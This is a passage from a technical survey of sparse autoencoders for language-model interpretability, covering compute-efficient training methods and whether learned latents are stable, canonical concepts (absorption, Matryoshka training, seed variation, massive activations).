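Usually only a few dozen latents are active on a token, so most of the multiplications in a training step involve a zero. To skip these multiplications, Gao and colleagues wrote two kernels, which are GPU programs that each perform a single operation. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. The other multiplies two dense matrices but computes only the entries that training will use.

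If 64 of the 131,072 latents in the autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B are active on each token, the decoder has to add up only 64 columns, which takes about 2,000 times fewer FLOPs than adding up all of them. Computing the gradients for the latents' strengths, the decoder weights and the encoder weights also takes about 2,000 times fewer, because inactive latents receive no gradient. The encoder's forward pass stays dense, because finding the largest pre-activations requires computing all of them. One of the six matrix products therefore stays at full size, so the total FLOPs fall at most sixfold.

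Skipping these multiplications does not reduce quality, because they would not have changed the result. In this example, the compute for training the autoencoder falls from 5.6 billion to about 0.94 billion FLOPs per token. Running Gemma still takes up to 18 billion, so the total for a single autoencoder falls by only about a fifth. The kernels save a larger share of the total for very wide autoencoders and for suites, where many autoencoders share the same activations. They save less while many latents are active, as at the start of training under Anthropic's 2025 recipe.

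In Gao and colleagues' largest runs, a naive program could be ten times slower than their optimised one. In the optimised program, the encoder's forward pass took up much of the remaining computation.

### Sending each activation to one small autoencoder

In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation in the encoder's forward pass with an idea from mixture-of-experts language models. Their Switch autoencoder consists of several small TopK autoencoders, called experts, and a router. The router computes a probability for each expert, and only the most probable expert encodes and decodes the activation. With 64 experts of equal size, the program computes only one sixty-fourth of the pre-activations, which also saves memory.

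Choosing an expert is a yes-or-no decision, so it gives the router no gradient. The program therefore multiplies the chosen expert's output by the router's probability for it, which lets the reconstruction error train the router. An extra loss term encourages the router to use all $N$ experts equally:

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of activations that go to expert *i*, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With two experts, an even split of activations and probabilities gives 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If every activation goes to one expert, and the router assigns that expert an average probability of 0.9, the result is 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8.

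On GPT-2 small, Switch autoencoders often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK autoencoders with about a tenth of the training compute, by using more latents. When Mudide and colleagues instead split a fixed total of 24,576 latents among 16 to 128 experts, both reconstruction error and downstream loss were consistently worse than for a TopK autoencoder with the same number of latents. Both were still mostly better than for ReLU and gated autoencoders, which used up to 128 times more FLOPs per activation.

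Duplication is the likely reason for the loss at equal width. If the router sends program code to one expert and dialogue to another, both experts need a latent for closing quotation marks. Between 5% and 10% of the latents in Switch autoencoders had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with none in the TopK autoencoders. The gap narrowed as the autoencoders grew, and the latents were as interpretable as TopK latents. But the method worked less well on MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream. The extra latents' weights also take up memory, even when their expert is idle.

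### Smaller encoders and decoders

Another way to reduce the encoder's work is to build many latents out of fewer encoder rows. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues divide the encoder into *h* heads, each with two groups of rows. If the groups have *p* and *q* rows, every pair of rows from the two groups forms a latent. The strength of the latent is

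$$\sqrt{u\,v}\ \text{ if } u>0 \text{ and } v>0, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

where *u* and *v* are the pre-activations of the two rows. Values of 4 and 1 give a strength of 2, while 4 and -1 give 0. TopK then selects among these strengths as usual.

The encoder thus computes $h(p+q)$ dot products for $hpq$ latents. With 1,024 heads and groups of four, 8,192 rows produce 16,384 latents, which halves the arithmetic. With 256 heads and groups of eight, 4,096 rows produce the same number of latents. This design, called KronSAE, cut the encoder's FLOPs by more than 40% in tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, while the share of variance explained fell by less than 1%. Language models' explanations of its latents scored at least as well as those for ordinary autoencoders, as long as each group had two or more rows.

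The drawback is that the latents in a head are no longer independent. A latent can be active only when both of its rows have positive pre-activations, and the individual rows often respond to several unrelated things. With 32 active latents, adding this restriction lowered JumpReLU's explained variance from 0.813 to 0.790 but did not lower TopK's. The decoder keeps its full size, so halving the encoder removes only a quarter of the weights. Kurochkin and colleagues treat the reduced computation as a side benefit.

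The dictionary can be smaller too. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Mendoza-Smith allows each latent's direction to be nonzero in only a few coordinates, chosen at random before training and then kept fixed. The encoder reuses the decoder's weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, whose residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, using 7 per latent reduced the number of learned decoder values 293-fold. This autoencoder recovered 84% as much prediction loss as a dense one, measured against zeroed activations, a generous baseline for the residual stream.

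However, a latent confined to 7 random coordinates cannot point along most directions. Its best possible cosine similarity with a random direction in 2,048 dimensions averages about $\sqrt{7/2048}$, or 0.06. If features can lie along any direction in the residual stream, such an autoencoder has to combine several latents to represent one feature. The autoencoder is trained to give each feature its own latent, and it may fail to do this even if it reconstructs activations fairly well. Mendoza-Smith found that using more coordinates per latent brings the reconstruction closer to a dense autoencoder's, at the expense of some of the computational saving.

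### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Researchers can also keep every weight but store it less precisely. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire, of Goodfire, compared eleven ways to reduce precision on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of the usual 32 had almost no effect, and neither did computing the matrix products in 8 bits. Problems began with lower precision for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight.

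The most sensitive test used the first token of each text, which the autoencoders had not seen in training. On Gemma, its activation is about 14 times as long as an ordinary token's. The table gives the reconstruction error on this token for autoencoders with 32,768 latents, relative to training at full precision:

| Weights | Adam's running averages | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.0 |
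| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0.99 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.2 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 23.5 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit | 24.4 |

Stochastic rounding helps because ordinary rounding erases small changes. Suppose the format can store only whole numbers and the running average is 3. An update to 3.2 rounds back to 3, and so does the next one. Stochastic rounding stores 3.2 as 4 20% of the time and as 3 the other 80%, so the result is right on average. It needs no extra memory and lengthens each training step by about 1.6%.

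A standard benchmark did not detect the damage. chanind-goodfire trained probes on the latents for 113 classification tasks, and using 8-bit averages changed the mean score by less than the difference between two full-precision runs with different random seeds. The score covers so many ordinary tokens that a failure on a rare kind of token barely changes it.

With the same penalty, JumpReLU autoencoders ended with 17 active latents per token at full precision but 70 with 8-bit averages. Rounding erased most of the small updates that should have raised the thresholds. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone largely fixed the problem, though the evidence comes from one short run.

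Storing the weights in 16 bits and Adam's averages in 8 reduced peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes (GiB; 1 GiB is 1.07 GB) at a width of 262,144 latents, and each step ran 1.4 times as fast. Recomputing the widest intermediate results in blocks instead of storing them also halves the memory, but makes each step 30% to 40% slower. With both changes, an autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents could be trained on a single H100 GPU alongside Gemma 2 2B, using 56.5 GiB. Recomputation alone, at full precision, allows half that width.

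This run lasted only 200 steps, and chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 latents. An autoencoder that fits on one GPU can also still be slow to train. At 0.78 seconds per step of 4,096 tokens, the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for autoencoders of this width would take about 35 days.

### Training fewer autoencoders

Neighbouring layers often have similar residual streams, since each layer only adds to what is already there. In *Group-SAE* (2024), Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues therefore train one autoencoder for several layers. They measure the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers on 10 million tokens, then repeatedly merge the two closest groups. They choose the fewest groups for which the largest angle within a group is, on average, below a limit. During training, each token's activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in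 the group.

If $A$ is the compute for producing the activations, $T$ the compute for training one autoencoder, $L$ the number of layers and $G$ the number of groups, the saving is

$$1-\frac{A+GT}{A+LT}$$

For Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents, $A$ is up to $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs and $T$ is $4.5 \times 10^{19}$. Sorting its 42 layers into 21 groups would save about 46% of the compute. Researchers would also have half as many latents to label.

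Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models, where it cut training costs by up to half with a slight loss in reconstruction quality. The latents were as interpretable as those of separate autoencoders, or slightly more so. The more demanding comparison is with other ways of spending the same reduced budget. This table shows how much the subject model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the real activation:

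| Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by similarity | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Evenly spaced groups | 5.4% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| A narrower autoencoder for every layer | 7.4% | 7.1% | 8.1% |

Sharing one autoencoder across a group of layers clearly worked better than narrowing the autoencoders. Evenly spaced groups did about as well as groups chosen by similarity, and better on the smallest model, so most of the benefit comes from sharing itself. However, a shared autoencoder is less useful for tracing computations, because its latents cannot specialise in what one layer adds.

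Researchers who do want separate autoencoders can start from ones they have already trained, as McDougall and colleagues did for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. This saved time and made it easier to reach the intended sparsity. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most latents carry over from a model's pretrained version to its tuned version without being reset.

McDougall and colleagues also used single-layer autoencoders to initialize crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which take much more compute to train. Joining the single-layer latents produced many duplicates, because latents in different layers often represented nearly the same concept. So they went through the layers in order, and each time they selected a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They scored similarity as the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder column and the later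 latent's encoder row, which measures how strongly the earlier latent's output would activate the later one.

The combined model starts with too many active latents because each layer contributes its own. The team therefore started with a high target for this number and lowered it over 50,000 steps, which kept training stable.

### Training on the subject model's predictions

End-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, spends more compute to get latents that matter for the subject model's output. The program puts the reconstruction into the subject model and trains the autoencoder to preserve the resulting predictions. Karvonen (2025) refined a shorter version, in which most of the training uses only the reconstruction error and a brief final phase also uses the predictions. For the final phase in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used the loss

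$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. The factor α, which the program treats as a constant when computing gradients, brings the two terms to the same scale. With an error of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.05, α is 4, so both terms equal 0.2 when β is 1. The researchers can then use one β for layers and widths where the raw values differ greatly.

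End-to-end training needs more compute because it runs more of the subject model. For an autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training runs only the first half of the model, which takes about 9 billion FLOPs per token. End-to-end training also runs the second half twice, once for the original predictions and once with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, and then passes gradients back through it. These three steps add about 27 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 5.6 billion for training the autoencoder itself.

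In a suite, all the autoencoders can share the original predictions, but each still needs its own second run and its own gradients. For a middle layer, that adds about 18 billion FLOPs per token, so each autoencoder takes about four times as much compute to train. If end-to-end training is limited to a final phase covering 1% of the training tokens, the increase is only about 3%. The rest of training can then use stored and shuffled activations. End-to-end training needs whole passages because attention in the later layers combines information from different tokens.

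### Solving for each activation separately

The encoder already saves compute. In 2021, Yun and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for every activation, while a sparse autoencoder learns one encoder and applies it to all of them, an approach called amortised inference. Several recent papers argue that this approach introduces errors, so better results would require using more compute on each activation.

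A small example shows how the errors arise. Suppose three features have the directions P = (1, 0), Q = (0.8, 0.6) and R = (0.8, -0.6). The encoder row for P should give a positive value when P is present and zero or less when only Q or only R is. No row can do this. Q and R add up to (1.6, 0), a positive multiple of P, so if the row's dot products with Q and R are both zero or less, its dot product with P is too.

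A threshold solves the problem only for some strengths. With the row (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.9, latent P correctly stays inactive when Q is present at strength 1, because P's pre-activation is 0.8. At strength 2, the pre-activation is 1.6 and P wrongly becomes active. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves more generally that an encoder of this kind cannot always find the right sparse code, even when the problem is solvable.

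In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Sun, Wang and Hu link the shared encoder to several known faults, including dead latents, latents that are active too often and concepts that split across many latents. Increasing sparsity tended to make several of these faults worse, while relying less on the shared encoder reduced them significantly. Their compromise, LocA-SAE, groups latents with similar directions, which takes less compute than optimising every code separately.

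Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, drop the encoder altogether. Their method, ConSDL, finds the strengths for each activation as follows:

1. It starts with every strength at zero.
2. It decodes the current strengths and computes the remaining error.
3. It takes the dot product of this error with every latent's direction and changes the strengths in proportion.
4. It subtracts a small amount from each strength, as an L1 penalty requires, and sets negative strengths to zero.
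5. After 30 rounds of steps 2 to 4, it adjusts the active latents for five more rounds without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage.

For an activation with Q at strength 2, this procedure moves towards a strength of 2 for Q and zero for P and R. The program updates the dictionary only after finding the strengths. An extra loss term penalizes latents that are active together and have nearly the same direction.

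Choi and colleagues measured the time per token on an H100, leaving out the subject model. For Pythia-160M, in microseconds:

| Latents | Encoding, TopK | Encoding, ConSDL | Training, TopK | Training, ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.12 | 2.28 | 0.36 | 3.00 |
| 6,144 | 0.21 | 4.26 | 0.59 | 5.30 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 8.22 | 1.05 | 10.45 |

Across this model and an image model, ConSDL took 8 to 12 times as long to train as ReLU and TopK autoencoders, and 19 to 68 times as long to encode. It needed about 12 times as many FLOPs for training and 69 times as many for encoding. These comparisons assume dense training. Sparse kernels would widen the gap, because a TopK autoencoder would then need one dense product per token, while ConSDL would still need at least 30.

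The relative increase is smaller when the compute for running the subject model is included. For the autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, 12 times the training compute would be $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Running Gemma adds up to $1.4 \times 10^{20}$, so the total would be less than four times the usual one. This assumes that 30 rounds are still enough at this width, but Choi and colleagues have tested only small models and at most 12,288 latents. In those tests, the extra training led independent runs to learn more similar dictionaries, with about the same reconstruction quality.

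Training an ordinary autoencoder and solving for the strengths only when analysing a text would take less compute. At the largest width in the table, solving would take about eight seconds per million tokens. Whether this helps depends on how good the dictionary is. Choi and colleagues tried it on artificial data with known features. For a TopK dictionary with 3,072 latents that closely matched the true directions, the correlation between estimated and true strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95. For a dictionary with 12,288 latents that had failed to find those directions, the correlation stayed at 0.02.

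Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues are more optimistic about this option in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. When they tested autoencoders on new combinations of features, solving for each activation's code separately improved the results substantially, even with a dictionary learned by an ordinary autoencoder. The two findings are compatible if their dictionaries were reasonably accurate. Better codes cannot make up for a dictionary that lacks the right directions, so in that case the extra compute has to go into training.

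### What a small experiment costs

Researchers can test a new training method without training a full suite of autoencoders. SAEBench, which introduces a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, estimates that a small experiment costs about one dollar. That covers training six autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents and a different sparsity level, on Gemma 2 2B activations from 200 million tokens. The estimate includes the cost of running Gemma, so reusing stored activations would lower it. According to the paper, experiments of this size are large enough to test ideas such as BatchTopK.

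The figure is plausible. Dense training of the six autoencoders takes about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, and running all of Gemma takes about $8 \times 10^{17}$. A GPU that sustains $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second would need 75 minutes for both, which would cost $2.50 at an assumed $2 per hour. Stopping Gemma at a middle layer and skipping inactive latents would reduce the time to less than half an hour and the cost to about 90 cents.

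A research project needs many such experiments, often at larger scales. Kurochkin and colleagues used about 330 H100 GPU-days to develop and test KronSAE, including preliminary work. At the same hourly price, that would cost about $16,000.

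## Do the latents stand for single, stable concepts?

Researchers claim that many sparse autoencoder latents respond to something a person can name. A more ambitious claim is that a dictionary contains the features the subject model actually computes with. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such features canonical units, meaning that the list of them would be unique and complete, and that none of them would divide into smaller units. A latent can be interpretable without being canonical.

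### Strong and weak activations

Researchers usually name a latent after the passages that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found one in their widest autoencoder that is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and this latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each language. When they held its activation at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

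A second model, Claude 3 Opus, also rated about 1,000 of the latent's activations, from 0 for text unrelated to the bridge to 3 for text that clearly fits. The strong activations fit well, but the weak ones included text about similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and unrelated subjects.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique published online, points out that most of the latent's activations are weak, and estimates by eye from the published graph that the name fits less than 10% of all its activations. This would matter if someone used latents as alarms. For example, Templeton and colleagues also found a latent for errors in code, and an alarm that went off whenever it was active would give many false positives. Requiring a stronger activation would reduce these but miss some real errors.

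One reply to the critique is to weight activations by their strength. Suppose a latent named after the bridge is active at strength 10 on 10 tokens about the bridge and at strength 0.5 on 90 tokens about other things. The name fits 10% of the activations but 69% of their total strength (100 out of 145). Templeton and colleagues similarly argue that the strongest activations influence the model most. They add that setting weak activations to zero can make a latent more specific without raising the reconstruction error much.

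Some of the weak activations may come from the subject model rather than the autoencoder. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, or the model might respond weakly to related ideas. But overlap between directions, a flawed dictionary or a slightly inaccurate label could also produce them, and Templeton and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

A name based on the text that activates a latent also leaves out how the latent affects the model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used only the weights to work out which next tokens each latent promotes. They looked for latents whose ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and meanings, and whose effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of the latents for Gemma 2 2B and 26% of those for Gemma 2 9B met these criteria. Removing these latents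 changed the score of their top token far more than removing other latents of similar size did.

These percentages are a poor estimate of how many latents are meaningful. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. Latents that fail may still play a role, for example by changing which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to.

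### Scores from random networks

Automated scores measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short explanation, and they cover far more latents than people could check. Heap and colleagues tested these scores by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Latents from the trained and random versions scored about the same in the largest model, but the gap was wider in small models. In another control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

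The control suggests an explanation. A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives a consistent vector for each token and preserves much of that information. Suppose the input vectors are sparse combinations $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which has the same sparse strengths along new directions. An autoencoder can find these directions, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain.

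Latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens at every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. The scores did not reflect this difference. A high score is therefore evidence that a latent's activity is easy to describe, but not that the subject model learned the concept in training. Heap and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

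Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder columns at their random starting values. In another, they fixed the encoder rows. In a third, the decoder columns could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

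| Measure | Fully trained | Partly frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly frozen autoencoders still learn during training. If the decoder is fixed, the encoder can learn when each latent should be active, and if the encoder is fixed, the decoder can learn each latent's direction. The third version allows even more learning. A decoder column that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to right angles, 0.6 is a strong match. The experiment is therefore better evidence against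 the measures than against the latents. Korznikov and colleagues also conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

### Splitting and absorption

One latent in a narrow dictionary often corresponds to several in a wider one. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million, two in one of 4 million and eleven more specific ones in one of 34 million. This feature splitting need not be a problem. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L", and a researcher can easily use the two together.

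Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe to predict that letter from the residual stream. Then they searched the Gemma Scope autoencoders for latents that also identified the first letter. In layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the model could spell and the probe classified correctly.

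On "short", a different latent was active: latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, the latent for S. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When Chanin and colleagues first took the S direction out of this latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. Latent 1085 had thus absorbed the first-letter information that latent 6510 represents on other S words.

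Sparsity rewards this. Suppose the subject model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1). Because "short" starts with S, its activation is (1, 1), while other S words have the activation (1, 0). Let the first latent have the direction (1, 0). Two choices for the second latent both allow perfect reconstruction:

| Second latent's direction | Active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
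|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | both latents, at strength 1 | 2λ |
| (0.71, 0.71) | only the second, at strength 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second choice, absorption, lowers the L1 penalty. It also reduces the number of active latents, which lowers JumpReLU's penalty and lets a TopK autoencoder use the freed place for another latent. The encoder can easily produce this pattern with the row (1, -1), which gives the first latent a pre-activation of 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

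Absorption lets the autoencoder use fewer active latents because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so one latent can represent both. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, its latent absorbed the other's direction. The other two features, which were still independent, were unaffected.

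To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words on which the probe was right, every first-letter latent was silent, and one other latent clearly supplied the letter. They found such cases in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. The measured rates are probably underestimates, because the measure excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. The test covers only spelling, and in Gemma only the first 18 layers, because by later layers the model has already moved the information about the letter to the position where it answers.

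Absorption makes a latent unreliable, and the latent's strongest examples cannot reveal this. The examples for latent 6510 all start with S, and nothing in them suggests that the latent fails to respond to "short". Absorption also affects latents that track meaning. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, its counterpart did not respond to "Lily" because a separate latent responded to that name.

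### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, discourages absorption by making the first latents in the dictionary useful on their own. Bussmann and colleagues choose a set $M$ of increasing group sizes, and the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, for every size $m$ in the set:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j w_j\Big) \Big\rVert^2$$

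They also add the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. The group sizes can be fixed or change randomly from batch to batch.

In the example with "short", let the group sizes be 1 and 2. If the second latent has absorbed "starts with S", the first latent is inactive on "short" and alone reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), an error of 2. If the first latent stays active, it alone reconstructs (1, 0), an error of 1. Both latents together reconstruct the activation perfectly in either case. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the nested loss but reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ. As a result, early latents tend to represent general concepts, and later latents add the details.

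Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka autoencoders on artificial features arranged in a tree, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does. An ordinary autoencoder absorbed parents into their children, whereas the Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true directions almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka training significantly lowered the absorption rate but made reconstruction slightly worse. It also made the latents' directions less similar to each other, which suggests that fewer latents combine several concepts.

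*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also states that Matryoshka training substantially reduces absorption and splitting but doesn't guarantee the same latents in every training run.

### Wider and narrower dictionaries

If autoencoders found canonical units, a wider dictionary would contain everything in a narrower one plus some new concepts. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. In a method they call stitching, they insert a latent from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds new information. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice. In that case, they can swap the new latent for the ones it overlaps with rather than add it.

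Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest autoencoder, 879 had a close match among the 768 in the narrowest, and 657 did not. One of the unmatched latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the narrowest autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, error rose by 0.59 for the narrower autoencoder and 0.29 for the wider one. Narrow autoencoders therefore miss some information altogether.

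Even very wide dictionaries miss concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million latents. More common concepts were more likely to have their own latent. The chance reached 50% when a concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working latents, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working latents to have that chance. A concept without its own latent can still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

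Many of the other latents in wider dictionaries are close to several latents from narrower dictionaries at once. Sparsity can explain this as well. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time. A wide dictionary has room for the nine, even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

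To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each column. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

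The experiment shows that a latent's direction need not be a basic element, even when the latent has a clear meaning. However, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the columns, and it doesn't prove that GPT-2 computes with the parts instead of the whole. A model could have a single unit for Einstein whose direction lies near those of related concepts.

### Different random seeds

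The random numbers that initialise an autoencoder should not affect which concepts it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They then paired the latents of the two runs one to one to maximise their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

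By this definition, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%. Both figures are far above chance, because two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost at right angles. But most latents depend on the seed. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

The latents that did not recur were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored well. The latent matched with it in the other run responded to short fragments inside longer words, and their directions were almost unrelated. Each run evidently finds only some of the interpretable latents. Latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, so recurrence is still a sign that a latent is interpretable.

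Longer training increased the overlap across seeds, so some of the instability may come from stopping too early. Wider dictionaries and a larger *k* reduced the overlap. ReLU and gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement for narrower ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2.

Matching latents one by one may also understate the agreement between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues showing that the subspaces latents span mostly recur, even though individual latents often don't. For instance, two runs might cover the same curved surface with latents in different places.

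### A few very large activations

Delisle and Tan found that, in several models, the latents that mattered most to the subject model were less stable than the dictionary as a whole. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, 5% to 11% of the top 50 recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

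They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that occur in a few coordinates, mostly on a few tokens such as the first one in a text. Because of them, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. The direction is the same in every run, but TopK autoencoders can build it in many ways. For example, the activation (10, 0) could come from one latent with direction (1, 0) at strength 10, or from two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, -0.6), both at strength 6.25, since their second coordinates cancel. The TopK constraint favors neither solution as long as both fit within its *k* latents.

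Latents of the second type seem important because removing one leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The latents responsible made up about 1% of the working dictionary, but they were concentrated at the top of the ranking, where researchers look for latents to study.

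The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. If it holds 99.9% of the variance, an autoencoder that reconstructs it perfectly and captures nothing else still explains 99.9% of the variance. The autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside this direction.

An L1 penalty favours the single latent in the example because its total strength is 10, while the pair's is 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Their main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output afterwards. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models.

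This correction fixes the ranking but does not make the whole dictionary stable, since only 44% to 68% of its latents recurred. The ranking problem does not affect every model. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred without any correction.

### More consistent dictionaries

Agreement between runs is of little use if it is unrelated to whether the runs find the true directions. Researchers can check this on artificial data, where they know those directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, some common and some very rare. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK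 came close to only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features, even when another autoencoder finds many more of them.

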